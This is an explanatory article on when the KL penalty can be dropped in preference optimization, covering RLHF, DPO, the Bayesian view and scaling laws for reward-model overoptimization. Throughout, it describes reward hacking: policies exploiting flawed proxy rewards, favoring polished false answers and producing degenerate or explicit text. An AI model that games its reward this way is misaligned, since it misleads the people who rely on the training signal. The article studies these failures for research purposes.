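# When is it safe to remove the KL penalty in preference optimization?

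## What is the KL anchor, and what counts as removing it?

Preference optimization is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model so that its responses score well with people, or with an automatic stand-in for people. The classic recipes also penalize the model for drifting from an earlier, trusted version of itself. The penalty grows with the drift, which is measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory. Because the earlier version stays fixed, the penalty acts as an anchor. Lambert's *Regularization*, a chapter of an online textbook, reports that most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) include the penalty as of 2026. Many newer recipes for reasoning models and software agents leave it out. Whether that is safe depends on exactly what a recipe omits and on what "safe" means.

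### The pipeline

OpenAI set the standard three-step pattern with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

Developers first take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on good example responses. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The fine-tuned model usually serves twice afterwards: as the starting point for the rest of training, and as the reference policy, the fixed model against which the penalty measures drift. ("Policy" is the field's word for a model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.)

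The next step is to train a reward model. The SFT model writes pairs of responses to many prompts, and labelers pick the better one in each pair. Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry assumption that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance a labeler prefers A to B is σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ is the logistic function. That chance is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, and 95% when A leads by three. Training minimizes −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the pairs, which makes the labelers' choices as likely as possible under the model. Because all the pairs come from the SFT model, the reward model extrapolates when it scores text very different from that model's responses.

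In the last step, reinforcement learning (RL), the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity it maximizes is

expected r(x, y) − β · KL(π || π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref the reference policy and β the strength of the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives the objective in this form, on the ground that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add a second reason: the penalty keeps responses varied, where pure maximization could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

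### KL divergence, worked once

The KL divergence of a policy π from its reference π_ref is the sum, over all possible responses y, of π(y) · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. This is the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities on the policy's own samples. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference gives each half the time, and training has moved the policy to 90% A. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. If the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, and β is 1, the move to 90% raises expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9, but the penalty subtracts 0.368, so the objective rises only from 0.5 to 0.532. Always giving A would raise the penalty to ln 2, or 0.693, and lower the objective to 0.307, which is worse than no training. The best policy under this penalty gives A 73% of the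 time, whereas at β = 0 the best policy always gives A.

The order of the two models matters. Because the average is taken over the policy's samples, the penalty is large when the policy produces text that the reference almost never would, and small when the policy stops producing text that the reference often produces. Dropping B altogether gave a KL of only 0.693 nats, but with the models in the opposite order it would be infinite. A policy that always gave one response, which the reference produces once in 22,000 tries, would have a KL of 10 nats.

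Training code estimates the KL divergence because computing it exactly would require summing over every possible text. The policy writes a response, and the estimate is the difference between the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to it. This difference is a sum of one term per token (a word or piece of a word). Implementations usually apply the penalty at each token and the reward model's score at the end of the response.

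A training run can have a nonzero β in its configuration file and still have no KL anchor. Code can subtract the KL estimate from the reward or add it to the loss function as a separate term. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an RL algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and that grades each response against others to the same prompt, adds it to the loss. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how each choice affects the gradient, the direction in which training pushes the model. Using the plain log-ratio as a loss term removes the anchor by accident, because the push toward the reference is zero on average. The reference's log-probability doesn't depend on the parameters being trained, so its gradient is zero, and the gradient of the remaining term averages to zero, adding only noise.

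GRPO uses a different estimate, which does pull toward the reference, but only weakly when the policy has moved far from it. For a response that is a thousand times more likely under the policy than under the reference, the correct coefficient on the pull is ln 1000, about 6.9, but GRPO's is 0.999. These results follow from algebra, assuming fresh samples from the current policy. The same β can therefore produce quite different anchors in two codebases. Reward scale matters too, because multiplying every reward by ten without changing β makes the anchor ten times weaker relative to the reward.

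### Where the penalty came from

The idea is older than large language models. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it in *Sequence Tutor* to networks that generate melodies and molecules. They kept a frozen copy of a network trained on data and penalized the RL policy for diverging from it. They did this because hand-made rewards, such as rules of music theory, were too incomplete to trust alone, and pure RL overwrote what the network had learned from data. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the method to chatbots in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. Those chatbots learned from a fixed batch of recorded conversations and could not test new replies, so overestimating the value of untested replies was a particular danger.

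*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the penalty to GPT-2, an early large language model from OpenAI. The penalty was meant to keep some randomness in the output and to keep the policy where the reward model was valid. In the style tasks, it also defined part of the task, because labelers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

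They also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. So for some experiments they set a target divergence and adjusted β during training to reach it. At each step the controller computed the relative error, (KL − target)/target, clipped it to ±0.2, and multiplied β by 1 + 0.1 × error. β therefore grew by up to 2% a step when the divergence was above the target and shrank when it was below. The targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 for cheerful text. For summaries they fixed β, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, describes a later return to small fixed values, or to no KL term at all.

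Ziegler and colleagues tried that last option too. Without the penalty, a policy trained to maximize a sentiment classifier's score wrote strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. Replacing the penalty with an explicit bonus for randomness also produced gibberish. These results show how complete the failure can be, but they come from one GPT-2 model and one crude classifier, so they are little evidence of how a modern reward model would fare.

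### DPO: the anchor inside a loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, skips both the reward model and the RL. It starts from the fact that the best policy under the penalized objective has a known form, the reference reweighted by exp(r/β). Turned around, that formula expresses the reward through the policy: up to a constant that depends only on the prompt, r equals β · log(π/π_ref). Put this into the Bradley-Terry loss and the constant cancels, which leaves

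−log σ( β · log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β · log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

The reference appears in the two denominators. The loss depends on how much more the policy has raised the probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference. β sets how large this difference must be to express a given preference. A 73% preference requires the two log-ratios to differ by 1 nat at β = 1 and by 10 nats at β = 0.1.

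The DPO loss has no separate KL term to remove. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the constraint enters implicitly, through the reference model. The loss is computed only on responses in the dataset, not on the policy's own samples. Setting β to 0 makes the loss a constant, log 2, so the model learns nothing.

### Three things people call "removing KL"

**Setting β to 0 in online RL** removes the starting model from the objective. The policy still generates new responses and the reward still scores them, and developers can still log the divergence from the starting model. Lambert's lecture shows such a run with the open model OLMo-2 7B and a reward from an automatic check. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbs while the divergence rises and then fluctuates, a pattern Lambert calls healthy.

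A developer can remove the KL anchor by replacing DPO with an offline loss that doesn't use the reference model π_ref. The best-known example is SimPO, which *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) connects to an objective that favors spread-out probability instead of closeness to a reference. The data still come from a fixed set of pairs, so the policy can't find errors in a reward model by trial and error, as an online policy can.

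**Replacing the fixed reference with a moving one** removes the anchor to the original model, even though the penalty stays in the formula and a paper may truthfully report a positive β. Each reset sets the measured drift back to zero, so the penalty restrains how far the policy moves between resets, but not its total distance from the original model. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with a coefficient of 0.001 and, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, or about 25 times over 10,400 steps. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also combines a penalty with periodic resets, to keep long runs stable.

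### Clipping is not an anchor

Most RL recipes contain another restraint that is easily mistaken for the KL anchor. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which collects a batch of samples and then takes several training steps on it. For each action (in a language model, each token), PPO tracks the ratio of the new probability to the probability when the batch was collected. Once that ratio leaves a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction that would improve the objective, moving it further brings no additional gain. PPO then collects a new batch and recenters the band on the current policy.

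The clipping band limits how fast the policy changes, but not its total drift. Even if no update ever took a ratio past 1.2, a token's probability could still rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 90% in fifty updates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) makes the same distinction: PPO's implicit penalty is relative to a recent policy rather than the initial one, yet it also makes drift from the initial policy grow much more slowly. So clipping may still restrain a run at β = 0, and a comparison "with and without KL" usually uses clipping in both runs.

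The term "KL penalty" is ambiguous because it can also refer to a penalty for moving away from the recent policy. Schulman and colleagues tested a variant with an explicit KL penalty between the old and new policies and a self-adjusting β. Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, have since proved that a KL penalty with a separate coefficient for each sample reproduces the gradient of clipping exactly. Clipping is thus also a KL penalty, but toward the recent policy rather than the reference. The GRPO objective in *DeepSeek-R1* combines a clip against the policy that produced the batch with a β-weighted KL penalty toward the reference.

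In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the GRPO baseline trained from scratch, so it had no reference model, and its "KL penalty" measured divergence from the policy that had just generated the batch. Without this term, training collapsed when rewards were sparse, and errors rose instead of falling. This result is good evidence for limiting updates, but it is no evidence for anchoring the policy to a reference model.

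### Three standards of "safe"

The **quality** standard requires that true quality not end below where it started. True quality means what the designers want, which can diverge from the proxy reward that training maximizes. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), summaries first improved with more optimization against the reward model, then got worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. A run that has passed its peak in true quality still meets this standard if it beats the starting model. This is the least demanding of the three standards and the one most experiments measure.

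**Retention** means that old skills, variety and safety training survive. A policy can improve at its task while losing abilities that the reward doesn't measure. InstructGPT lost ground on public language benchmarks. The KL penalty evidently wasn't enough to prevent this, and OpenAI responded by also mixing ordinary text prediction back into the objective. Drift from the initial model still matters, though, since Lambert's chapter reports work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which forgetting of earlier tasks closely tracked the KL divergence from that model.

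Avoiding **rare harm** means that very bad outputs that were rare stay rare. Averages barely change when such outputs become more common. If a disastrous response goes from one in a million to one in a thousand and everything else keeps its proportions, the KL divergence is about 0.006 nats, far below the 6 to 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed. In their project, a coding error flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, in such a way that the policy still stayed close to natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned overnight to write only fluent, sexually explicit text, whatever the prompt.

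## Is the KL term a Bayesian prior?

In one exact sense, the KL term is a Bayesian prior. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective is the one Bayes' rule would produce if the reference policy were a prior over responses and the reward were evidence. On this reading, setting β to 0 discards the prior. The equivalence doesn't establish that the evidence is reliable or how much weight it deserves, and real training runs stop before they reach the maximizing policy.

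### Deriving the best penalized policy

Take a single prompt and write the objective as a sum over its possible responses y:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

The reward r is the same thing as β · log exp(r/β), so it can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) ]

This is almost a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the terms π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1. Call their sum Z, and divide each by it to get a proper distribution:

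π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π || π*)

Z doesn't depend on the policy, so maximizing the objective over any set of policies a network can represent means minimizing the KL divergence to π*. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the unique best policy overall. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this proof, which requires a positive β and rewards with an upper bound. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) derives the same formula by calculus, using a Lagrange multiplier to make the probabilities sum to 1.

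The two-response example from the previous section can be used to check this. The formula gives response A a probability of e/(e + 1), which matches the 73% stated there. The objective's maximum is log Z, about 0.620. The policy that gave A 90% of the time falls short of that maximum by 0.088, which equals its KL divergence from the 73% policy.

The result predates its use in language models. Dymetman's companion note, *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), traces it to work in control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007). Language-model researchers largely rediscovered it on their own.

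### Reward as evidence

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by a likelihood (how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true) and rescales the products to sum to 1. The formula for π* has the same form. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the reference policy as the prior, r/β as the log-likelihood, and π* as the posterior. On this view, training is variational inference, the standard technique of searching for the distribution closest to a posterior that is too complicated to compute.

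The Bayesian derivation assumes that rewards are never above zero, so that exp(r) can be a probability. It treats exp(r(y)) as the probability that response y counts as "optimal", then finds the distribution of responses given that they are optimal. The assumption restricts little, since adding a constant to every reward leaves π* unchanged.

Korbak and colleagues argue against β = 0 because, without the penalty, the objective is highest when the policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, so the optimal model gives the same answer every time. They stress that this problem is different from reward hacking or poor exploration. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the optimum would still be a single response, and developers would lose the spread of probabilities that lets them measure a model's uncertainty or combine several attempts at a question.

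They also cite empirical evidence. RL without the penalty had degenerated in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation, while a non-RL method that minimizes a divergence to a target distribution did about as well as penalized RL. They concluded that penalized RL works because it matches a distribution. The first part of this argument is weaker now, because the OLMo-2 run in Lambert's lecture did not degenerate at β = 0.

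### A prior, a flawed reward and three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a mediocre answer, a good answer, and a polished answer that is false. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. The proxy rewards are 1, 2 and 4, because the reward model scores polish highly even when the answer is false. The true rewards are 1, 2 and 0.

At β = 1, the formula multiplies the three probabilities by e, e² and e⁴, or about 2.7, 7.4 and 54.6. The products are 1.90, 2.14 and 0.55. Dividing each by their sum, 4.59, gives the row for β = 1.

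| β | Mediocre | Good | False | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70% | 29% | 1% | 1.32 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 41% | 47% | 12% | 1.82 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 31% | 59% | 3.07 | 0.72 |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 4.00 | 0 |

A mild update helps because most of the probability taken from the mediocre answer goes to the good one. The true reward peaks at about 1.37, near β = 1.3. The trained policy is worse than the reference below about β = 0.8, even though the proxy reward keeps rising to 4.

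*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formula that explains the turn. The difference between any quantity's average under π* and under the reference equals its covariance with exp(r/β) across the reference's responses, divided by Z. The average true reward therefore improves only if responses with a larger exp(r/β) tend to have a higher true reward. At β = 1, they barely do. At β = 0.5, exp(r/β) is 2,981 for the false answer and 55 for the good one, so the false answer dominates the covariance even though the reference gives it only once in a hundred tries.

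### What Bayes' rule takes on trust

The calculation for β = 0.5 combines the prior and the evidence correctly, but the evidence is wrong. Subtracting 4 from each proxy reward turns exp(r) into a probability, as the derivation of Korbak and colleagues requires. The mediocre answer then has a 5% chance of being optimal, the good answer 14%, and the false answer 100%. Fan calls exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood" and the whole operation a generalized Bayes update. "Pseudo-likelihood" is the more careful term, because a developer can exponentiate any score, whether or not it is a sound estimate of a probability.

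The prior matters just as much. If the reference had given the false answer a probability of 0.0001, with the difference going to the good answer, the same reward model at β = 0.5 would have produced a true reward of 1.74 instead of 0.72. But a better prior only lowers the β at which the problem appears, and at β = 0.25 the false answer is again as likely as the good one. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, but language models rarely assign exact zeros. Instead, they assign whole responses extremely small probabilities, which a large enough ratio of reward to β can overcome.

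For a Bradley-Terry reward model, β = 1 has a natural interpretation because the target multiplies the reference's odds of one response over another by the odds that a labeler prefers it. Halving β squares the likelihood, which amounts to counting the same evidence twice, and β = 0.1 counts it ten times. The derivation gives no reason to prefer any of these values, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little guidance on choosing settings.

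Resetting the reference policy during training makes β even harder to interpret, because its effect depends on the number of resets. An appendix to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that solving the penalized problem k times, each time using the previous solution as the reference, gives the same policy as solving it once with β/k. In Bayesian terms, ten rounds at β = 1 count the same evidence ten times.

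### A run at β = 0 stops short of the limit

The collapse argument concerns the optimum, but training doesn't begin there. Mirror descent is an idealized form of training that shows how the policy moves toward the optimum. Each update maximizes expected reward minus a KL penalty of strength 1/η toward the *current* policy, where η is the step size. The derivation above applies to every update, so each one multiplies the policy by exp(η · r) and rescales it. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes this process starting from the base model. After t updates, the policy is the reference multiplied by exp(ηt · r) and rescaled. This is the optimum for a penalty of β = 1/(ηt), even though the objective contains no KL penalty toward a fixed policy.

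Whether the three-response run is safe depends on when it stops. With a step size of 0.01, the policy reaches its best true reward after about 75 updates. It matches the β = 1 row of the table at 100 updates, drops below the reference at about 124, and matches the β = 0.5 row at 200. By update 500 it gives the false answer 99.9% of the time, though it never fully reaches the collapsed optimum.

Real optimizers don't exactly follow the mirror descent path. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyzes plain gradient ascent on expected reward for a softmax policy over a handful of outcomes. The gradient on each outcome's logit is the outcome's current probability times its advantage (its reward minus the average reward). At the start of the three-response example, this gradient is 0.197 for the good answer and only 0.027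 for the false one, because the policy so rarely produces the false one. The good answer therefore pulls ahead at first, whereas under exact mirror descent the false answer gains on it from the first update.

The same weighting by probability causes trouble when two responses are equally good. The formula for π* keeps them in the proportions the reference gave them. Under gradient ascent, if both score above average, the more common one gets the larger push and its lead grows. Random sampling adds to the drift. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, proved that when every response earns the same reward, so that there is nothing to learn, sampling noise alone still reduces a model's expected randomness from step to step, under a condition on the curvature of the entropy. (How much variety trained models lose in practice is a separate,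 empirical matter.)

With verifiable rewards, many responses usually pass the check and tie for the highest reward. At β = 0, every policy that is always correct therefore scores 1 and is optimal, whether it gives one answer or thousands. Dymetman shows that a very small positive β breaks the tie between these policies sensibly. As β approaches 0, the target approaches the reference restricted to its correct responses. If a check passed the mediocre and good answers above and rejected the false one, the limiting target would give the mediocre answer a probability of 71% and the good one 29%.

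### Separating the target from the route

Part of the framing is still useful despite these objections. Korbak and colleagues separate the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. A model may behave badly because the target was bad or because training missed a good one, and this separation distinguishes the two failures, which look alike from outside. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, the target itself is bad, so a better optimizer would only make the model match it more closely.

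*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses the distinction to show that keeping the penalty does not always prevent collapse. Relative probabilities in the target grow exponentially with differences in reward. At β = 0.001, the value DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, scoring 0.01 higher multiplies a response's probability relative to another's by about 22,000. A policy that fully optimized this objective would have almost no variety wherever rewards differ even slightly, because the target itself has almost none. The paper's remedy is to change the target by raising the rewards of good responses that the reference policy rarely gives.

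Dymetman's toy example shows the other failure, in which the target is fine but the network can't represent it. There are five possible responses, three of them correct. One policy is correct 93% of the time and keeps the correct responses in nearly their original proportions. A second is correct 98% of the time but gives a single response 88% of the time. For β below about 0.06, the second policy scores better on the objective, although the ideal target is much closer to the first. Lowering β moves the target toward full correctness with full variety, but the best policy the network can represent may become less varied.

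Separating the two also lets developers skip training. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri et al., 2026) treats a proprietary model that developers can't retrain as the prior and samples from the posterior directly. The method runs several attempts at a task in parallel, uses a small learned model to predict which are going well, and periodically drops weak attempts and duplicates strong ones. It beat prompting on three agent benchmarks and, with enough computation at run time, also beat GRPO training of an open model. Such a sampler inherits every flaw in the reward, but it leaves the original model unchanged.

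In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) report that "explicit KL penalties often don't change much" compared with stopping a run once it reaches a chosen KL divergence. Their evidence is the OpenAI study of reward-model overoptimization, where the penalty raised proxy reward at a given divergence but not true reward. They had reason to hope for a larger effect, because their safety proposal depends on fine-tuned models remaining predictors of text, conditioned on some observation, and the Bayesian result would support that. They describe training with no penalty as an infinite update, in which the model takes the observation as absolute truth. They suspect that some restraint on the divergence is necessary and that its form matters less, since early stopping and PPO's limit on each step also limit how far a policy moves.

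Hubinger and colleagues don't think the Bayesian theorem carries over to those implicit restraints, because fine-tuned models often settle on one kind of high-reward answer in a way the theorem's ideal posterior would not. Two policies with equal true reward can also differ. The penalized runs earned more proxy reward at the same distance from the reference, so they must have learned something different, which might show up on prompts outside the experiment. Where a penalty is in use, Hubinger and colleagues recommend building the reward from the log of a human's estimated probability that the response has the desired property, so that the likelihood term in the Bayesian update is an actual likelihood. Failing that, they recommend a bounded reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference. That limit is 2.7 times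 at β = 1 and 22,000 times at β = 0.1.

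## How does true quality change as a policy leaves its reference?

True quality usually rises to a peak and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps climbing. The three-response example had this shape by construction, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* established it for real language models. In that study, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the curve, fitted formulas to it and tested what moves its peak. Almost all of their RL runs had no KL penalty, so the results describe what happens at β = 0.

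### A reward model in place of people

Tracking true quality throughout a run would take a huge number of human judgments. Gao and colleagues instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" model and defined its score as the true reward. They created 100,000 comparisons by marking the response with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They held back a tenth of these for validation and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized against the proxies and used the gold model only to grade the results.

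They optimized with PPO, mostly on a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged, but the kept responses follow a different distribution from the drawn ones, so it also has a KL divergence from the reference, which can be calculated from n.

The gold score for a single prompt jumps around as more responses are sampled, and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many prompts. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the response with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge" (proxy 0.23, gold 0.48). Out of 100, it was a rambling answer about a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34). Out of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score slightly above the sponge's.

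### The two formulas and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and set the initial policy's average true reward to zero. The averages then fit

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

RL: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

where a governs the early climb and b the bend downward. Each method has its own fitted values of a and b.

For best-of-n, true reward peaks at d = a/(2b), where the slope a − 2b·d reaches zero. It falls back to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL is four times as large.

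For RL, the slope is a − b − b·log d. It reaches zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak lies at

d* = exp(a/b − 1)

and the true reward there is b·d*. The curve returns to zero at exp(a/b), which is e times as far out, or about 7.4 times the KL. As an illustration, take a = 1 and b = 0.4. Then d* is about 4.5, a KL of 20 nats, and the true reward peaks at 1.79. By 148 nats the whole gain is gone. Any run that stops before then meets the quality standard.

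| b (with a = 1) | KL at the peak | True reward at the peak | KL where the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 nats | 1.36 | 55 nats |
| 0.4 | 20 nats | 1.79 | 148 nats |
| 0.3 | 106 nats | 3.09 | 786 nats |

The RL curve is fairly flat near its peak. Whatever a and b are, stopping at half the ideal KL loses about 5% of the best possible gain, and stopping at double loses about 8%, so a developer needs only a rough idea of where the peak is. But even a rough estimate can be hard to get, because the peak's location is sensitive to b. In the table, cutting b from 0.4 to 0.3 multiplies the ideal KL by five.

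Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then accurately predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The RL formula has weaker support. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it probably fails close to the reference. Gao and colleagues kept it because a variant with a finite slope extrapolated substantially worse, and a power law needed an extra parameter but ended up close to the logarithm.

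### What moves the peak

With larger reward models, true quality peaked later and higher. When the policy and the amount of data were fixed, the coefficients changed smoothly with the reward model's parameter count. For RL, the same value of a worked for every reward model size, and only b changed, falling as the models grew, as the table illustrates.

More preference data also helped, but Gao and colleagues found no simple law for how much. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Making four passes over the same comparisons didn't change the gold score, but making one pass over four times as many raised it substantially.

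*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) provides the missing law for best-of-n. The highest true reward that best-of-n could reach grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M did almost as well, at 99.0%. The pattern also held for reweighting by exp(r/β), the ideal penalized policy of the previous section.

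Aouad and colleagues model the true rewards of responses as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. For a KL of K and any positive t, the average gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. Minimizing over t gives a bound of σ√(2K), which is linear in d. The data also limit the gain to at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), more drift can't increase the gain, because the labels contain no further information about which responses are good. Under this theory, ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats of KL. That figure can't be used to set a KL budget for an RL run, because Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies against their proxies and RL uses far more KL than best-of-n.

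Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher true reward and gained less, but true reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and true reward. Two sizes are too few to show that policy size doesn't matter, and later evidence suggests that it does. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, online RL with a bonus for randomness in place of the reference produced severe overoptimization in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model at KL values that caused no immediate collapse in the 1-billion and 6.9-billion versions. A KL limit that worked for one model may therefore be wrong for others in the same family.

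Developers can also retrain the reward model partway through training, on new comparisons of the current policy's responses. If a and b stay the same in every round and distances add across rounds, splitting a total distance d into k rounds raises the final true reward by b·d·log k. In the illustrative case, splitting the distance into four rounds would raise it from 1.79 to 4.28.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round the gold score turned negative beyond about 200 nats. The runs had a KL penalty, but with β at 0.0001 it subtracted only 0.02 from the reward at 200 nats. In later rounds the score stayed positive even at high KL, and the gains leveled off after about three rounds. The best results came from pooling all the comparisons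 and restarting the policy from the SFT model each time. Continuing from the previous round's policy, as the formula assumes, did much worse, and the mean gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Those policies had already overoptimized in the first two rounds, and more accurate reward models did not help them recover. The formula's large bonus is therefore plausible only if each round stops early.

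### Why the curve turns down

Independent, normally distributed noise in the reward model can't explain the fall in true quality. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus such noise, and the true reward is also normally distributed. When a response scores c points above average on the proxy, its expected true reward is c · Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise)) above average. If the two variances are equal, expected true reward rises half as much as the proxy reward. Whatever the noise variance, expected true reward never falls as the proxy reward rises.

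Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a proxy may learn to reward length without limit, and the policy will eventually write answers far longer than is useful. They attribute much of the early shortfall in true reward to ordinary noise, and interpret b as a measure of the proxy's failure outside its training data. This fits the finding that b shrinks as reward models get larger.

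True quality doesn't always rise and then fall when the proxy is flawed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its scores are all wrong, but it still ranks responses correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring response never hurts on average. The same paper cites an analysis of inference-time methods by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in which quality can also fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favor the responses that optimization makes more common.

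The synthetic setup omits some possible failures. The gold model stands in for human labels, so the experiment can't capture cases where labelers choose a response that only appears to match what they want. The gold and proxy models also came from the same GPT-3 family and may make the same errors. The policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, so Gao and colleagues advised caution in extrapolating the results, and today's models are far more capable.

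### The penalty sweep

In one set of experiments, Gao and colleagues varied β, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. With larger penalties, the policy settled at a smaller divergence from its starting point. But when they plotted true reward against KL, the runs followed the same curve, so a penalized run had about the same true reward as an unpenalized run stopped early at the same divergence.

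At a given KL, penalized runs earned more proxy reward, but this only widened the gap between proxy and true reward. Because the penalty showed no benefit, all the other RL runs used β = 0.

So in this experiment the penalty limited how far the policy drifted, but it didn't make a given amount of drift any safer. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If the illustrative run peaked at step 1,000, it would be back at its starting quality by about step 2,700 and would keep getting worse. Stopping a run in time at β = 0 and choosing a positive β that lets the policy settle near the peak both require knowing roughly where the peak is.

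The sweep is limited evidence for dropping the penalty in general. It covers one policy size, one reward-model size and one algorithm, and Gao and colleagues warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's clipping also restrained every run. Gao and colleagues noted that this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, though they didn't know why. The next section covers later tests of the result in other settings, which compare finished runs with and without the penalty.

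They also warned against using KL to compare how hard different methods have optimized. Choosing the best of 60,000 responses uses only about 10 nats of KL, while RL needs far more to improve a policy or to degrade it. Some changes to a policy add KL without affecting proxy or true reward, and a small, targeted change can greatly alter its behavior while adding little KL. When they plotted true reward against proxy reward instead of KL, RL and best-of-n looked much more alike, though RL reached a somewhat higher peak. A safe KL limit found with one method is therefore a poor guide to the limit for another.

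### The same hump in DPO

DPO also overoptimizes, even though it trains no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. All three losses depend on a margin, which is β times the difference between the policy-to-reference log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows. IPO penalizes the squared distance from a margin of 1, and SLiC's loss stops falling once the margin reaches 1.

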